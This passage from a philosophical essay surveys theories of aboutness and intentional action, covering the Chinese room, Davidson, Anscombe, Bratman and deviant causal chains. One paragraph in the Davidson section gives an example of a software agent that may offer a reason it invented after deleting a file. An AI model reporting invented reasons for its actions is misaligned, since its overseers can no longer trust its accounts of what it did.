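The *systems reply* is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook, understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rulebook and leave the room, making him the whole system, and still not understand a word. But running the program in his head might produce an understanding of Chinese that he couldn't detect, in which case his sincere denial in English wouldn't show that the system lacked understanding. The system's good answers don't show that it understands either, so neither side seems to have an argument.

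The *robot reply* is that the computer should have cameras and arms, so that its symbol for hamburgers is connected to actual hamburgers. Searle points out that anyone who gives this reply concedes his conclusion that the program alone isn't enough. He adds that if he were inside the robot, the signals from the cameras would be more meaningless symbols to him. His opponents can easily accept that the program isn't enough, because accounts based on causes, functions or needs all require more than a program. And if the content of the robot's states depends on what they do for the robot, it doesn't matter what the man inside understands, just as it doesn't matter that none of Aunt Bertha's neurons understands English.

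### Content from experience

Searle has to explain what he has when he reads English and lacks when he manipulates Chinese symbols, and consciousness is a large part of his explanation. Defenders of *phenomenal intentionality*, such as Terence Horgan and John Tienson, go further and hold that all original content comes from what it is like to have experiences.

Suppose a computer feeds a brain in a vat exactly the signals your brain receives, so its experiences are just like yours. When it seems to you that there is a tree ahead, it seems so to the brain as well. The brain's experience can be accurate or inaccurate, since there either is a tree ahead of it or there isn't. The brain has never encountered a tree, so this content apparently doesn't depend on causal contact with trees. Many people have the same reaction to Swampman.

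Experience might also settle whether a person is thinking of a cow or of undetached cow parts. She seems to know which it is, and if the two thoughts are different experiences, that would explain how. However, many philosophers doubt that thoughts have any distinctive feel beyond the words and images that go with them, and the argument fails if thoughts have no such feel.

Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment suggests that experience can't fully settle what our thoughts are about. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its rivers is XYZ instead of H₂O. A person here and her double there could have exactly the same experiences, but her thoughts about "water" would be about H₂O and her double's would be about XYZ. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Searle's 1983 reply that each of them is thinking of something like the stuff that causes her present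 experiences of a clear, drinkable liquid, which is a different substance on each planet. That would work, but it implies that a child who wants some water is thinking about the causes of her own experiences, just as Searle's account of intention seemed to imply that she thinks about causation whenever she reaches for a cup.

Unconscious belief is a harder problem. Someone in a dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France. Searle holds that an unconscious state is mental only if it could become conscious. But a pill could also produce a conscious thought about Paris, and the pill isn't about Paris. Her belief seems to differ from the pill in its place among her other states, such as the way it will guide her when she books a train, and that is much closer to function than to experience. Uriah Kriegel, who defends phenomenal intentionality, instead holds that unconscious states get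 their content from interpretation. On his view, Dennett is roughly right about unconscious states but wrong about conscious thoughts.

Some unconscious states seem unable to become conscious. In an experiment cited by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people with impaired vision looked at two drawings of a house, identical except that one showed a fire in the part they couldn't consciously see. They insisted that the drawings were the same. But when pressed to say which house they would rather live in, they chose the house without flames more often than chance. Perhaps they were faintly aware of the flames, or perhaps something put them off the picture without representing a fire. If neither is true, they had a state about the fire that they could not bring to consciousness.

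### Is even human aboutness original?

Dennett denies that people have original aboutness in Searle's sense. In his 1987 essay *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality*, he describes a vending machine that goes into a certain state when someone inserts an American quarter. If a metal slug of the right size and weight sets off the state, the machine has made a mistake. Its owners then ship it to Panama and use it to sell drinks for quarter-balboa coins, which have the same size and weight as American quarters. Although nothing inside the machine has changed, the state now signals a quarter-balboa because people use the machine differently, and an American quarter sets it off by mistake.

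He then imagines someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century. She has herself frozen and builds a robot to protect her capsule until then. The robot has to find power, foresee dangers and perhaps make plans of its own. If its states are about things only because of the purpose she gave it, then by the same reasoning our own aboutness is derived too, because natural selection built people as machines for preserving their genes.

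Searle can reply that natural selection has purposes only in the "as if" sense, and so has no aboutness to pass on to us. If aboutness always had to come from a maker who already had some, nobody could ever have had any. This is a good objection to calling human aboutness derived, but it doesn't show that the robot's aboutness is derived. Having a maker can't disqualify the robot from having original aboutness, since a person assembled by scientists molecule by molecule would presumably still have thoughts of her own.

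Interpretation raises a similar worry. An interpreter's beliefs are also about something, so if all content came from interpreters, each interpreter would need another. Dennett avoids this by holding that the patterns exist whether or not anyone adopts the stance. But then people's states have content without an outside interpreter, and so they have original aboutness in the ordinary sense. He is really denying that anything beyond the best interpretation of a person settles exactly what she is thinking of. Someone who is sure she is thinking of a cow, and not of undetached cow parts, may find that hard to accept.

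The table below shows whether a thing has states about the world under each account. Fodor offers only a sufficient condition, so "not shown" means his account gives no reason to think the thing has such states.

| Source of content | Footprint | Thermostat | Bacterium swimming towards sugar | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying information (early Dretske) | To a low degree | To a low degree | To a low degree | Yes, but with too many contents |
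| Asymmetric dependence (Fodor) | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Yes, if thoughts meet his conditions |
| Function | No | Derived only | Yes for Millikan, probably not for Souza Filho | Yes, but new concepts are hard to explain |
| Need | No | No | Yes for enactivists, less clear for Sims | Yes, but not what each thought is about |
| Interpretation (Dennett) | No | Minimal | Minimal | Yes |
| Conscious experience | No | Derived or "as if" | "As if", unless it has experiences | Yes |

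## Explaining an action by what the agent intended

According to the action criterion, what the agent intended must explain the event. But many explanations mention something in a person's mind without showing that she did anything on purpose. Someone who knocks a cup off a table might say she thought she saw a face at the window and jumped. That explains why the cup fell, but it doesn't show that she intended to knock it off.

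### The question "Why?"

Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies, the sense in which the answer gives a reason for acting. She admitted that this definition is close to circular, because to say which sense of "Why?" she means is to say what a reason for acting is. Timing doesn't separate reasons from other causes either. In her example of the falling cup, seeing a face comes before the fall and causes it, but isn't a reason for it. God and the Good Life's *Anscombe's Intention*, an annotated selection from the book, includes her comparison with a killer who says "He killed my father". The father's death also came before the killer's act, but it is a reason for that act.

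Anscombe therefore looked at answers that reject the question. One is "I was not aware I was doing that". Another, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the agent knows what she is doing only because she has noticed it, like someone who sees in a mirror that she is frowning. The woman who jumped is harder to exclude, because she can say what startled her without observing herself. Anscombe called the face a "mental cause" and contrasted it with motives like revenge, which involve ideas of good and harm. She accepted that the distinction is sometimes unclear, as when someone says "I put it down because he told me to".

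Someone who answers "for no particular reason" when asked why they are doing something isn't rejecting the question, so people can doodle or fidget intentionally. But Anscombe thought that if this were the only answer anyone could give, there would be no such thing as intentional action.

She also argued that when we call an action intentional, we are not describing an extra feature it had at the time. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls her approach "strikingly social". It is less clear how this approach applies to animals, since a cat stalks a bird on purpose but can't tell anyone why. We can answer for the cat that it is after the bird, but as Huoranszki argues in *Intentional Actions and Final Causes* (2023), "giving a reason" then seems to mean only ascribing a goal.

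### One event under several descriptions

A man sawing a plank may not know that the plank is oak, or that it belongs to Smith. In Anscombe's view, sawing the plank and sawing Smith's plank are the same action under different descriptions, and he knows what he is doing under the first description but not the second. Similarly, when Oedipus intentionally struck a man, he unintentionally struck his father with the same blow.

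In Anscombe's best-known example, a man moves his arm up and down to pump water into the cistern of a house. He knows that someone has poisoned the water, and he wants the people in the house to die. His arm also casts a shadow on a rockery, and the pump clicks in a rhythm. Some descriptions of what he is doing form a series. He moves his arm to work the pump, works the pump to fill the cistern, and fills the cistern to poison the inhabitants. Each step is what he intends in taking the one before. He is also casting the shadow, but that is not part of the series.

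A 1963 paper by Davidson, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), gives a simpler case. A man flips a switch, turns on the light and illuminates the room. Without knowing it, he also alerts a prowler that he is home. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions. The man flipped the switch because he wanted to turn on the light, but this wasn't his reason for alerting the prowler.

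This shows that the action criterion needs a small amendment. Under the current version, an *event* is an intentional action if it meets certain conditions. Davidson can agree that this event is an intentional action, since it is intentional under one of its descriptions. But we usually want to know whether the man alerted the prowler on purpose, and the criterion doesn't settle that. It would be better to call an action intentional under a description if what the agent intended explains it under that description. Philosophers who count several actions here instead of one don't need the amendment, but they still need a separate explanation for each action.

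### Davidson's argument that reasons are causes

When Davidson wrote his paper, many philosophers believed that reasons could not be causes. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, they thought that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" didn't give a cause of Gilbert's kneeling. On this view, giving a reason redescribes an action so that it makes sense, as when we say that a driver who raised his arm was signalling a turn.

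Davidson agreed that reasons make sense of actions. He held that whenever someone acts for a reason, she has a favourable attitude, such as a desire or a sense of duty, towards actions of some kind, and believes that her action is of that kind. He called this pair the *primary reason*. The man at the switch wanted to turn on the light and believed that flipping the switch would turn it on.

However, a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. The driver approaching a turn may raise his arm to wave to a friend, even though he knows that he ought to signal and that raising his arm is the way to do it. Davidson also describes a man who poisons Charles and has two motives, to save Charles pain and to get him out of the way. Either would make sense of the poisoning. He had both, so if only one moved him, the difference must be that he poisoned Charles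 *because* of that one. Davidson concluded that the primary reason for an action is its cause.

Davidson presented this as the best available account of "because" and left it to his opponents to offer another. One of their several objections was that causes must be logically independent of their effects, whereas wanting to turn on the light is logically connected to turning it on. Davidson answered that the connection depends on how we describe the two events. For example, "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is trivially true, but the event it describes still caused the fire.

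Another objection was that causes require laws, and there are no strict laws about how people respond to threats, for example. Davidson replied that a law need not use the terms we use to describe the cause. If a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*, nobody expects a law about events reported on those pages.

The argument also applies to the software agent. If a user has asked it to free up disk space and to remove outdated files, deleting one old file serves both purposes. Either instruction could sensibly explain the deletion, but that doesn't show which one led to it. If asked, the agent may only give a reason invented afterwards.

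Davidson didn't claim that an action is intentional whenever a primary reason causes it. A reason can cause an action by accident, through what philosophers call a deviant causal chain, so anyone who accepts his argument still has to say which causal routes make an action intentional.

### Goals instead of causes

Huoranszki accepts that intentional actions have causes, but denies that their causes make them intentional. He thinks behaviour is intentional when it occurs for the sake of an end, and that we can't reduce this to facts about what caused it. In an example he takes from Aristotle, a creditor who wants his money back goes to the market for some other purpose and happens to meet his debtor, who pays him. The creditor's trip helped to cause the result he wanted, but he didn't go for the sake of that result, so he got his money by accident.

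Some philosophers hold that a movement is intentional if the agent herself causes it. Huoranszki disagrees and describes a patient who hopes his leg will rise when a neurologist taps his knee. When it does, Huoranszki argues, the patient himself has moved it, but not intentionally. If he had raised it on purpose, he wouldn't have had the reflex he was hoping for. This example isn't a counterexample to Davidson's view, because the patient's hope played no part in moving his leg.

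Huoranszki's objection to explaining actions by acts of will is closer to the action criterion. A person can will to move a table, but making it move just by willing that it move would be magic. So what she wills is already an intentional action, and her willing can't explain what makes the action intentional. Pacherie's account of motor representations may avoid this objection, since the forces and grip they encode can be specified without mentioning intentional action.

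He also argues that animals can act intentionally without representing their goals. A spider can try to spin a web, yet he finds it far-fetched to credit spiders with desires and intentions. If he is right, the action criterion can't be a necessary condition for intentional action, because the spider acts intentionally without having intentions. The criterion could still be a sufficient condition.

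The main difficulty for Huoranszki is that not everything that happens in an agent for the sake of an end is intentional. Runners sweat in order to cool down, but not on purpose. He answers that people who do something intentionally also *try* to do it, meaning they do what they can in the circumstances for the sake of doing it. A runner doesn't try to sweat, but this seems to restate the difference between sweating and acting without explaining it. Davidson can at least say that none of the runner's desires or beliefs caused her to sweat.

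A view based on goals also has to address what makes it true that the man who poisons Charles did it for one end and not the other. We could ask whether he would have put the poison away if a doctor had offered to relieve Charles's pain. We would then know which desire his behaviour depended on, which sounds a lot like knowing which desire caused it. Huoranszki could treat such facts as mere evidence of the man's goal, but he would then have to accept that nothing more basic makes it his goal. This seems to be the main drawback of calling goal-directedness irreducible.

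### Does acting intentionally require intending that very thing?

In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) argues that the Simple View, as he calls it, is false. This view holds that to do something intentionally, one must intend to do it, which seems obvious in the case of a person who intentionally starts her car.

Bratman imagines someone playing two video games at once, one with each hand, trying in each to guide a missile to a target. There is a reward for hitting either target. She is skilled, but both games are hard and she doubts that she will succeed at either. She also knows that she can't hit both targets, because the games are linked and shut down if she is about to hit both at once.

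It makes sense for her to play both games. Suppose she has a 30% chance of hitting each target, whatever happens in the other game. If she plays only one, her chance of the reward is 0.3. If she plays both, her chance of hitting exactly one target is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42.

Suppose she hits target 1 in just the way she was trying to. Bratman's argument is then:

1. She hits target 1 intentionally.
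2. If the Simple View is true, she intended to hit target 1.
3. She was trying just as hard to hit target 2, so she intended to hit that as well.
4. It is irrational to intend two things that one knows one can't both do.
5. But she has done nothing irrational, so the Simple View is false.

One objection to the fourth step is that the demand for consistency applies only to intentions about the future. Bratman replies that the player's intentions as she plays may be part of her plan for the day, and that we don't allow people more inconsistency in their beliefs about the present than in their beliefs about the future. Some philosophers argue that intending incompatible ends can be rational if it improves one's chances of success. Bratman answers that the player needs only to *try* to hit each target to get the reward.

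It is hard to deny the first step, that she hit target 1 on purpose. In Bratman's case, she watches each target separately, adjusts each hand to what she sees, and stops trying to hit target 1 when she sees that she has hit it. If she had instead fired a single shot at two targets close together, it would be right to say that all she did intentionally was hit one of them.

A defender of the Simple View might also suggest that she had two conditional intentions, to hit target 1 unless she hit target 2, and to hit target 2 unless she hit target 1. These are consistent, because hitting exactly one target satisfies both. But this gives up the Simple View as stated, since she never intends unconditionally to hit target 1.

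Bratman concludes that someone who does a thing intentionally must intend something, but not necessarily that thing. The player may have intended only to try to hit each target. Her intention still explains why she hit target 1, so the action criterion can cover her case as long as it doesn't require her to have intended the hit itself. But intentions also help to explain results that are clearly not intentional, such as alerting the prowler. Bratman can distinguish the player's case by pointing out that she wanted to hit target 1, watched it to guide her attempt, and succeeded through skill. Side effects that an agent foresees are harder to classify.

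### Intentions as parts of plans

In 1963 Davidson took "James went to church with the intention of pleasing his mother" to be a fuller description of James's going to church, which implies that he had a suitable desire and belief. He didn't think that an intention was a state. This account leaves out people who intend to do something but haven't started. Davidson later regarded intending as the basic notion.

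Bratman starts with these intentions about the future and treats them as commitments that help people plan. This explains why intentions, unlike desires, shouldn't conflict, since nobody can carry out a plan that includes incompatible actions. An intention can also settle a choice between two options that look equally good given everything the agent believes and wants.

Settling on a plan affects what a person thinks about next. Bridewell (2022), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*, gives the example of someone who decides to walk to a bakery. She can now plan to stop at a neighbouring shop and have a sandwich for lunch tomorrow, but she can't buy more than she can carry. She doesn't have to decide everything in advance, and might intend to buy rye bread "and maybe something else". If she tells other people her plan, they can rely on it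 too.

An intention also differs from a belief about what one will do. Bratman might intend to stop at a bookstore on his way home but doubt that he will, because he tends to be absent-minded on his bike. Paul Grice held that intending requires believing that one will succeed, which Bratman's case seems to refute. Requiring only a belief that success is more likely than not leads to the problem with thresholds that Dretske found for information. Someone might have a 70% chance of doing each of two independent things, but only a 49% chance of doing both. She could then rationally intend each but not both, although intentions are supposed to combine into larger plans.

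*Disjunctivism about Intending* rejects the idea that intending is a plan-like state. It argues that acting with an intention is either doing the thing intentionally or trying and failing to do it intentionally, and that the two cases share no state of intention. This would be a problem for the action criterion if the criterion needs such a state to explain actions. But it seems easier to explain how people coordinate their actions over days or weeks if they have intentions before they act.

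Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, formalised Bratman's account as a specification for artificial agents, stating when an agent may drop a goal. An agent that dropped its goals whenever something slightly better came up would be hard to plan around. Such commitments can also explain actions that beliefs and desires leave unexplained. Suppose that on Monday a woman was equally attracted by a concert and a dinner, both on Friday, and chose the concert. Her beliefs and desires on Monday don't explain why she bought a ticket the next day and turned down the dinner, but her intention to go to the concert does.

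## Causing an action in the right way

The second clause of the action criterion requires the event to result from a change in the agent that the agent intended. Davidson describes a naval officer who presses a button to ring for tea and instead fires a torpedo that sinks the *Bismarck*. The officer sank the ship, though not on purpose. If a wave had thrown him against the button, the ship would still have gone down, but he wouldn't have sunk it, because he wouldn't have meant to move his finger. So something like the second clause seems right as a condition on what an agent does at all. Whether it helps to identify what the agent does on purpose depends partly on which change it refers to.

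### A movement or a decision

The change could be a bodily movement. A queen moves her hand, emptying a vial of poison into the king's ear, and the poison kills him. Davidson argues that her killing the king is the same action as her moving her hand, described by one of its effects, because once she has moved her hand, she doesn't need to do anything more for the poison to kill him. He concludes that moving our bodies is all we ever do, and that everything else is what those movements cause.

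If he is right, the criterion needs rewording. The queen's hand movement causes the king's death, which is not an action of hers. It doesn't cause her action of killing him, because the movement and the killing are the same event. The clause makes better sense as a condition on bringing something about. The queen brings about the death intentionally if, among other things, a movement she intended causes it.

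People often can't describe the movements they make. Someone tying her shoelaces may not know what each finger does, and may be unable to make the same movements without the laces. Davidson says she still knows what she is doing under the description "moving my fingers in just the way needed to tie my shoelaces". He says the same about muscles and brain events, since a man who raises his arm intends to do with his body whatever it takes to make the arm go up.

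On the other reading, the change is an inner one, such as a decision. The rising of an arm would then result from an earlier change. But the clause requires the agent to have *intended* that earlier change, and people don't usually intend their decisions. The woman who was equally attracted by a concert and a dinner may have intended to make up her mind, but she can't have intended to decide on the concert, because then she would already have decided. Some inner changes are intended, as when an insomniac calls up a dull memory to put herself to sleep. But a criterion that covered only such cases would leave out nearly everything people do.

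### The regress and basic actions

Requiring the intended change to be an intentional action itself threatens a regress. Suppose a man turns on a light by moving his finger. The finger movement would need an intended change to make it intentional, which might be the contraction of a muscle in his forearm. That contraction would need an intended change of its own, and so on without end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, Arthur Danto worried that an agent could then never begin an action, since there would always be something else to do first. The regress doesn't follow if the requirement is only part of a sufficient condition, because actions could then be intentional in some other way. But every action would have to start in that other way, so an account that leaves it out is missing the most important part.

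Basic actions are supposed to stop the regress. An action is basic if the agent doesn't do it by doing something else. An action can be basic in what the agent knows how to do without being basic in this sense. A pitcher may be able to move his arm in just that way only when throwing a ball, but he still pitches *by* moving his arm, so the pitch is not basic in this sense.

Davidson thinks that basic actions are bodily movements, if we read "bodily movements" broadly enough to include standing fast and mental acts like deciding. A man moves his finger by contracting his muscles, but Davidson doesn't count the contracting as a more basic action. It causes the finger to move, but it doesn't cause the man to move his finger, because contracting the muscles and moving the finger are the same action. Other philosophers think that only trying is basic, since someone can try to move without moving.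 William James's patient with an anaesthetised arm, for example, tried to raise it while someone held it still. On either view, we still have to say what makes the basic action intentional.

Some philosophers doubt that there are any basic actions. Michael Thompson describes someone who pushes a stone from one point to another. She also intentionally pushed it to the halfway point, and to the point halfway to that, and so on, so there always seems to be a smaller action by which she did the larger one. The push can be divided this way, but that doesn't obviously bring back the regress. A stone rolling downhill also covers half the distance first, and a quarter before that, but this doesn't stop it from starting to roll. Douglas Lavin adds that if a basic action is made up of events that aren't themselves the agent's actions, she has no more control over what happens within it than over something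 that happens to her. This would be a serious problem if her intention only started the action, but the intention could also guide the action to its end.

Davidson thinks we can't explain a basic action by saying that the agent herself, and not any event in her, causes it. If her causing it is a separate event, that event is either another action, in which case the first wasn't basic, or something she doesn't do, which is more mysterious than what it was meant to explain. If it isn't a separate event, saying that she caused the action adds nothing to saying that she did it.

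The natural alternative is that a basic action is intentional because the agent's intention causes it. This avoids a regress because she needn't have intended to have that intention. But intentions can also cause movements by accident.

### The climber, the nephew and the wild pigs

Davidson imagines a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This want and this belief so unnerve him that his hold loosens. They gave him a reason to loosen his hold and caused it to loosen, but he didn't let go on purpose.

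In a story Roderick Chisholm told in 1966, a man wants to kill his uncle for the inheritance and drives off to do it. The thought of the killing agitates him so much that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Davidson borrows a third story from Daniel Bennett. A gunman misses his victim by a wide margin, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death.

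The causal chain goes wrong at different points in these stories. For the climber, it goes wrong before the movement, so he doesn't perform an intentional action at all. The gunman fires on purpose but doesn't kill on purpose, because the chain goes wrong after the movement. The nephew's case is mixed because his agitation comes between what he wanted and the fatal swerve, but he was driving on purpose, and his driving also helped to cause the death.

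In Davidson's story, the climber wanted to let go but never chose to. He didn't intend the loosening of his hand, so the second clause excludes him. But suppose he does decide to let go there and then, and the decision so horrifies him that his hand goes slack before he can carry it out. Now the loosening is a change in him that he intended, it causes the other man to fall, and what he intended helps to explain the fall. By the criterion, he dropped the man on purpose, but in fact he didn't. Since the criterion gives a sufficient condition, this case refutes it as it stands. Someone could insist that he must have *made* the change intentionally, and not merely have intended a change that then occurred, but that requirement started the regress.

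The clause doesn't clearly exclude the nephew, who didn't intend to swerve but did intend to press the accelerator. It doesn't exclude the gunman either, since he intended the movement of his finger on the trigger.

Davidson concluded that an agent's beliefs and desires must cause her action "in the right way" if it is to be intentional, and he despaired of saying what the right way is. If we could list conditions under which an intentional action of some kind always follows, he argued, we would have a law and wouldn't need to mention causes. But he thought a serious law would have to be about physical states or behaviour, not beliefs and desires. Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, defends this pessimism, and Tännsjö, in *On deviant causal chains* (2009), argues that a causal theory doesn't need a general criterion. Huoranszki blames the idea of efficient causes for the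 problem, and thinks that only an agent's goals can separate the right chains from the wrong ones. But Paul, in *Deviant Formal Causation*, argues that rivals of the causal theory have their own deviance problem, so giving up on causes may not solve it.

### What the intention represents

One repair is Searle's proposal that intentions refer to themselves. When someone raises an arm, their intention in action represents that the arm will go up because of that very intention. This deals with the climber as Davidson described him, because that climber had no intention in action. It may also deal with a climber who has decided to let go but not yet begun, since a prior intention represents an *action* that it will cause, and a hand going slack isn't an action. The theory has more trouble with a climber who begins to open his fingers, feels himself doing it, and is so shocked that his whole hand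 goes limp. His intention in action was that his hand should open because of that intention, and it did. The content requires the intention to cause the movement, but doesn't specify how.

A natural response is to include the route in the content too. David Armstrong proposed that the chain of events must roughly follow the agent's practical reasoning, and Alfred Mele and Paul Moser later proposed that it must follow her plan. The gunman expected the trigger to fire the gun, the bullet to hit the man and the wound to kill him. He didn't expect pigs to be involved, so on this view he didn't kill the man intentionally.

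But it is unclear how detailed the plan has to be. If a bullet drifts two centimetres in the wind and still kills the man, the gunman killed him on purpose. If it bounces off several objects before hitting him, most people would hesitate to say so. Requiring the shot to match a rough plan ("the bullet will hit him") would count both killings as intentional, while requiring it to match an exact plan would exclude both. Plans also help little with what happens inside the agent, since hardly anyone plans how an intention will move their hand.

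Other repairs concern what comes between the intention and the movement. Magill, in *Actions, Intentions, and Awareness and Causal Deviancy*, observes that the immediate cause of the climber's slip is his awareness of what he is contemplating. In 1992 Mele suggested that forming the intention must be the proximate cause of the action, which would rule out an attack of nervousness in between. But nerve signals always come in between, so we still need a reason to allow the signals and not the nervousness.

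### Guidance and control

Harry Frankfurt argued in 1978 that an agent guides an action while she is performing it, so it is a mistake to look only at what comes before the movement. The climber's want causes his hand to loosen and then has no further influence on it. John Bishop and others make a similar point in terms of sensitivity. If the rope had been stickier, the frightened climber wouldn't have opened his hand any wider, and if he had noticed a safety latch holding the other man's rope to his own harness, his hand would still have gone slack. Someone letting go on purpose would have adjusted to both.

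Guidance seems to be the most promising idea so far, but if it requires correction along the way, it excludes too much. A person can snap her fingers on purpose, even though the movement is over before she could correct it. Requiring guidance of the outcome also excludes too much. Davidson describes a man who presses hard as he writes to make ten carbon copies. He can't tell whether the tenth is coming out, so he can't adjust to it, but if it does come out, he has made it intentionally.

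The guidance condition may also be too permissive. Imagine a surgeon who can read a paralysed patient's intentions from a scanner and move his arm with an electrode, as Wilder Penfield moved his patients' limbs. Whenever the patient intends a different movement, she changes the current to match. His intentions guide the arm from start to finish, but the surgeon seems to be the one moving it. One could exclude any causal chain that runs through another person's choices. That seems right if the surgeon might refuse, but if a computer did the same job, we would probably say that the patient was moving his own arm with its help.

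Recent work on control draws on cognitive science. Wayne Wu holds that agents in deviant cases don't pay attention in the way action requires, and Joshua Shepherd (2021) locates the failure in the causal pathways that make flexible agency possible. If flexibility means being able to reach a result in many ways, it can't be necessary for intentional action, because a patient who can move only one eyelid can still blink on purpose to mean "yes". Reliable success isn't necessary either, since Bratman's video game player hits a target on purpose though she would usually miss.

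### Two counterfactuals and a third

Christian List and Peter Menzies analysed causal control in terms of what makes a difference. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, says that a mental state is the difference-making cause of a person's action if two counterfactuals are true:

1. Without that state, the person would not act in that way.
2. The person would still act in that way in other circumstances like the actual ones, provided they had that state.

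In List's example, he votes "yes" in a committee by raising his arm. He wouldn't raise it without the intention to vote "yes", and with that intention he would raise it even if the circumstances were slightly different.

In the climber's case, the first counterfactual is probably true, because if he hadn't wanted to be rid of the weight, nothing would have unnerved him and he would have held on. The second is probably false, because on a calmer day he could have had the same want and belief and kept his grip. So on this test, his want and belief don't make the right kind of difference to whether his hand loosens.

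That verdict depends on his nerves being unreliable. If the same thought made his hand go slack every time, both counterfactuals would be true, and he still wouldn't be letting go on purpose. (It would be different if he knew this about himself and called up the thought in order to drop the man. Tännsjö argues that a climber who uses his nerves in this way is acting, and this fits the second clause, because calling up the thought is an inner change that he intends.)

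The test can also be too strict. Davidson's poisoner had two motives for killing Charles, mercy and greed. If he acted out of mercy but would otherwise have acted out of greed, the first counterfactual is false of his merciful intention, even though he acted on it. The second counterfactual is false of Bratman's player when applied to hitting the target, because she would usually miss in similar circumstances, but it works better when applied to the movements of her hand.

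In *The Deviance in Deviant Causal Chains*, McDonnell uses a related idea, that we should describe a cause in exactly as much detail as its effect required. Sophie is a pigeon trained to peck at anything red. If she pecks at a scarlet triangle, it is misleading to say that she pecked because it was scarlet, since she would have pecked at a crimson one too. Similarly, the climber's thought unnerved him because it was about harming someone, not because it was about loosening his hold. Other thoughts of harming someone would have had the same effect, so it is a fluke that what he thought of doing matches what his hand did.

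McDonnell first treats this as a condition on all causes, but sees that it may be too strong. We ordinarily accept that drinking hemlock killed Socrates, even though many other poisons would have killed him too. He therefore suggests that causal theories of action could add the condition for their own purposes.

The idea suggests a third counterfactual, which asks what would have happened if the agent had intended something else:

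3. If the person had intended a somewhat different movement, they would have made that movement instead.

This is false of the climber even if his nerves are perfectly reliable and he has decided to let go. If he had intended to pay the rope out slowly, or to cut it with a knife, the horror would still have opened his hand at once. It is true of the person who snaps her fingers, because she could have intended to snap them more softly or with the other hand, and would have done so. It also rules out a case that the first two allow. A shy man intends to blush to look modest, and the intention embarrasses him so much that he blushes, as he would on any similar occasion. If he had intended to turn pale, he would still have blushed.

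### Standing still, habits and thoughts

Even a sentry who stands still on purpose makes changes in himself, because his muscles constantly correct his balance. Davidson could say that he intends whatever they have to do to keep him still. That answer doesn't work for a woman who deliberately lets her neighbour's plant die, because none of her movements kills it. The clause therefore has to cover changes that an agent intentionally doesn't make. The third counterfactual extends easily to these, since she would have watered the plant if she had intended to.

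Cases in which the agent couldn't have moved are harder to judge. Suppose a patient intends to lie still for an operation and doesn't know that an anaesthetic has already paralysed her. She wouldn't have moved even if she had intended to, so by the third counterfactual she isn't lying still intentionally. That may be correct, because the drug alone is keeping her still. But she is doing what she means to do, and it would be odd to tell her afterwards that she had only tried to lie still.

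Habits raise a different problem, because people carry them out with little thought. A woman who locks her front door on her way out may not remember doing it a minute later. She may still have intended to lock it, since, as McDowell (2011) notes, acting intentionally doesn't require an intention formed beforehand. Suppose she had meant to leave the door open for a plumber. If she would have left it open, then her intention controlled what she actually did, and she locked the door on purpose. If she would have locked it anyway, the habit was running without her intention. A habit also runs without intention when someone who has moved house absent-mindedly drives to her old address. She doesn't drive there on purpose, even though she may turn the wheel on purpose at each corner.

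In purely mental acts, the intended change is itself a thought. A man who multiplies 17 by 6 in his head comes to think "102". He intended to think of the product, whatever it was, but he didn't intend to think "102", because he didn't yet know the answer. Similarly, someone tying their shoelaces knows that they are moving their fingers in whatever way is needed to tie them. If the man had intended to multiply 17 by 7, he would have had a different thought. Deciding is an exception, because the woman who decided on the concert had no prior intention that settled which way she would decide. Perhaps she intentionally made up her mind, and did so by deciding to go to the concert.

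### An amended clause

The version of the clause that best survives these cases has one part for basic actions and another for their effects:

*An agent makes a change in herself intentionally, as a basic action, if her intention to make it produces it without her doing anything else as a means, and if a somewhat different intention would have produced a correspondingly different change. Intentionally not making a change works the same way. She brings about a further event intentionally if such an action or omission leads to it in roughly the way she was trying to bring it about.*

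The table applies the clause as first stated, on the reading that the change is a bodily movement, and then the amended version.

| Case | Done on purpose? | Original clause | Amended clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The queen poisons the king | Yes | Met | Met |
| Someone raises her arm | Yes | Not met | Met |
| A woman lets her neighbour's plant die | Yes | Not met | Met |
| The climber decides to let go, and his hand goes slack | No | Met | Not met |
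| The nephew runs over his uncle | No | Met, by his driving | Not met |
| The gunman's shot stampedes the pigs | No | Met | Not met |
| A paralysed patient means to lie still | Unclear | Not met | Not met |

The amended clause doesn't define intentional action in simpler terms, because it relies on the notions of intending and trying. Davidson expected that any account would have to rely on intention. The clause is also vague about how different the other intention may be and how closely the route must match what the agent was trying to do. This makes the bullet that bounced off the church bell a borderline case. The patient whose surgeon moves his arm is another. He meets the condition on basic actions as long as she always follows his intentions, but if she sometimes hesitated, whether he still met it would depend on how often we require the match to hold.

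## Telling intended outcomes from side effects

Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance. He knows the fire will also destroy his neighbour Alice's car, and it does. The same movement of his hand causes both results in ways he expected, but he seems to have been trying to get only the payout. The amended clause relies on this difference without explaining it.

In this plan, the payout is Bob's *end*. Burning the garage is a *means*, because he does it to get the payout. Losing the car is a *side effect*, which he foresees but doesn't aim at, either as an end or as a means. These classifications don't depend on what Bob likes or dislikes. He may hate losing the garage and be pleased about losing the car.

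### Direct and oblique intent in law

Courts have to draw this distinction because the seriousness of a crime often depends on it. In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, Ashton (2021) surveys how they do so, mainly in England and the United States. A person *directly* intends a result if it is her aim, or if she brings it about as a means to her aim. In an English case from 1960, a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption, and the court held that he had intended to corrupt a public official. The result doesn't have to be likely. An assassin who fires from so far away that he expects to miss still directly intends the death if the bullet hits.

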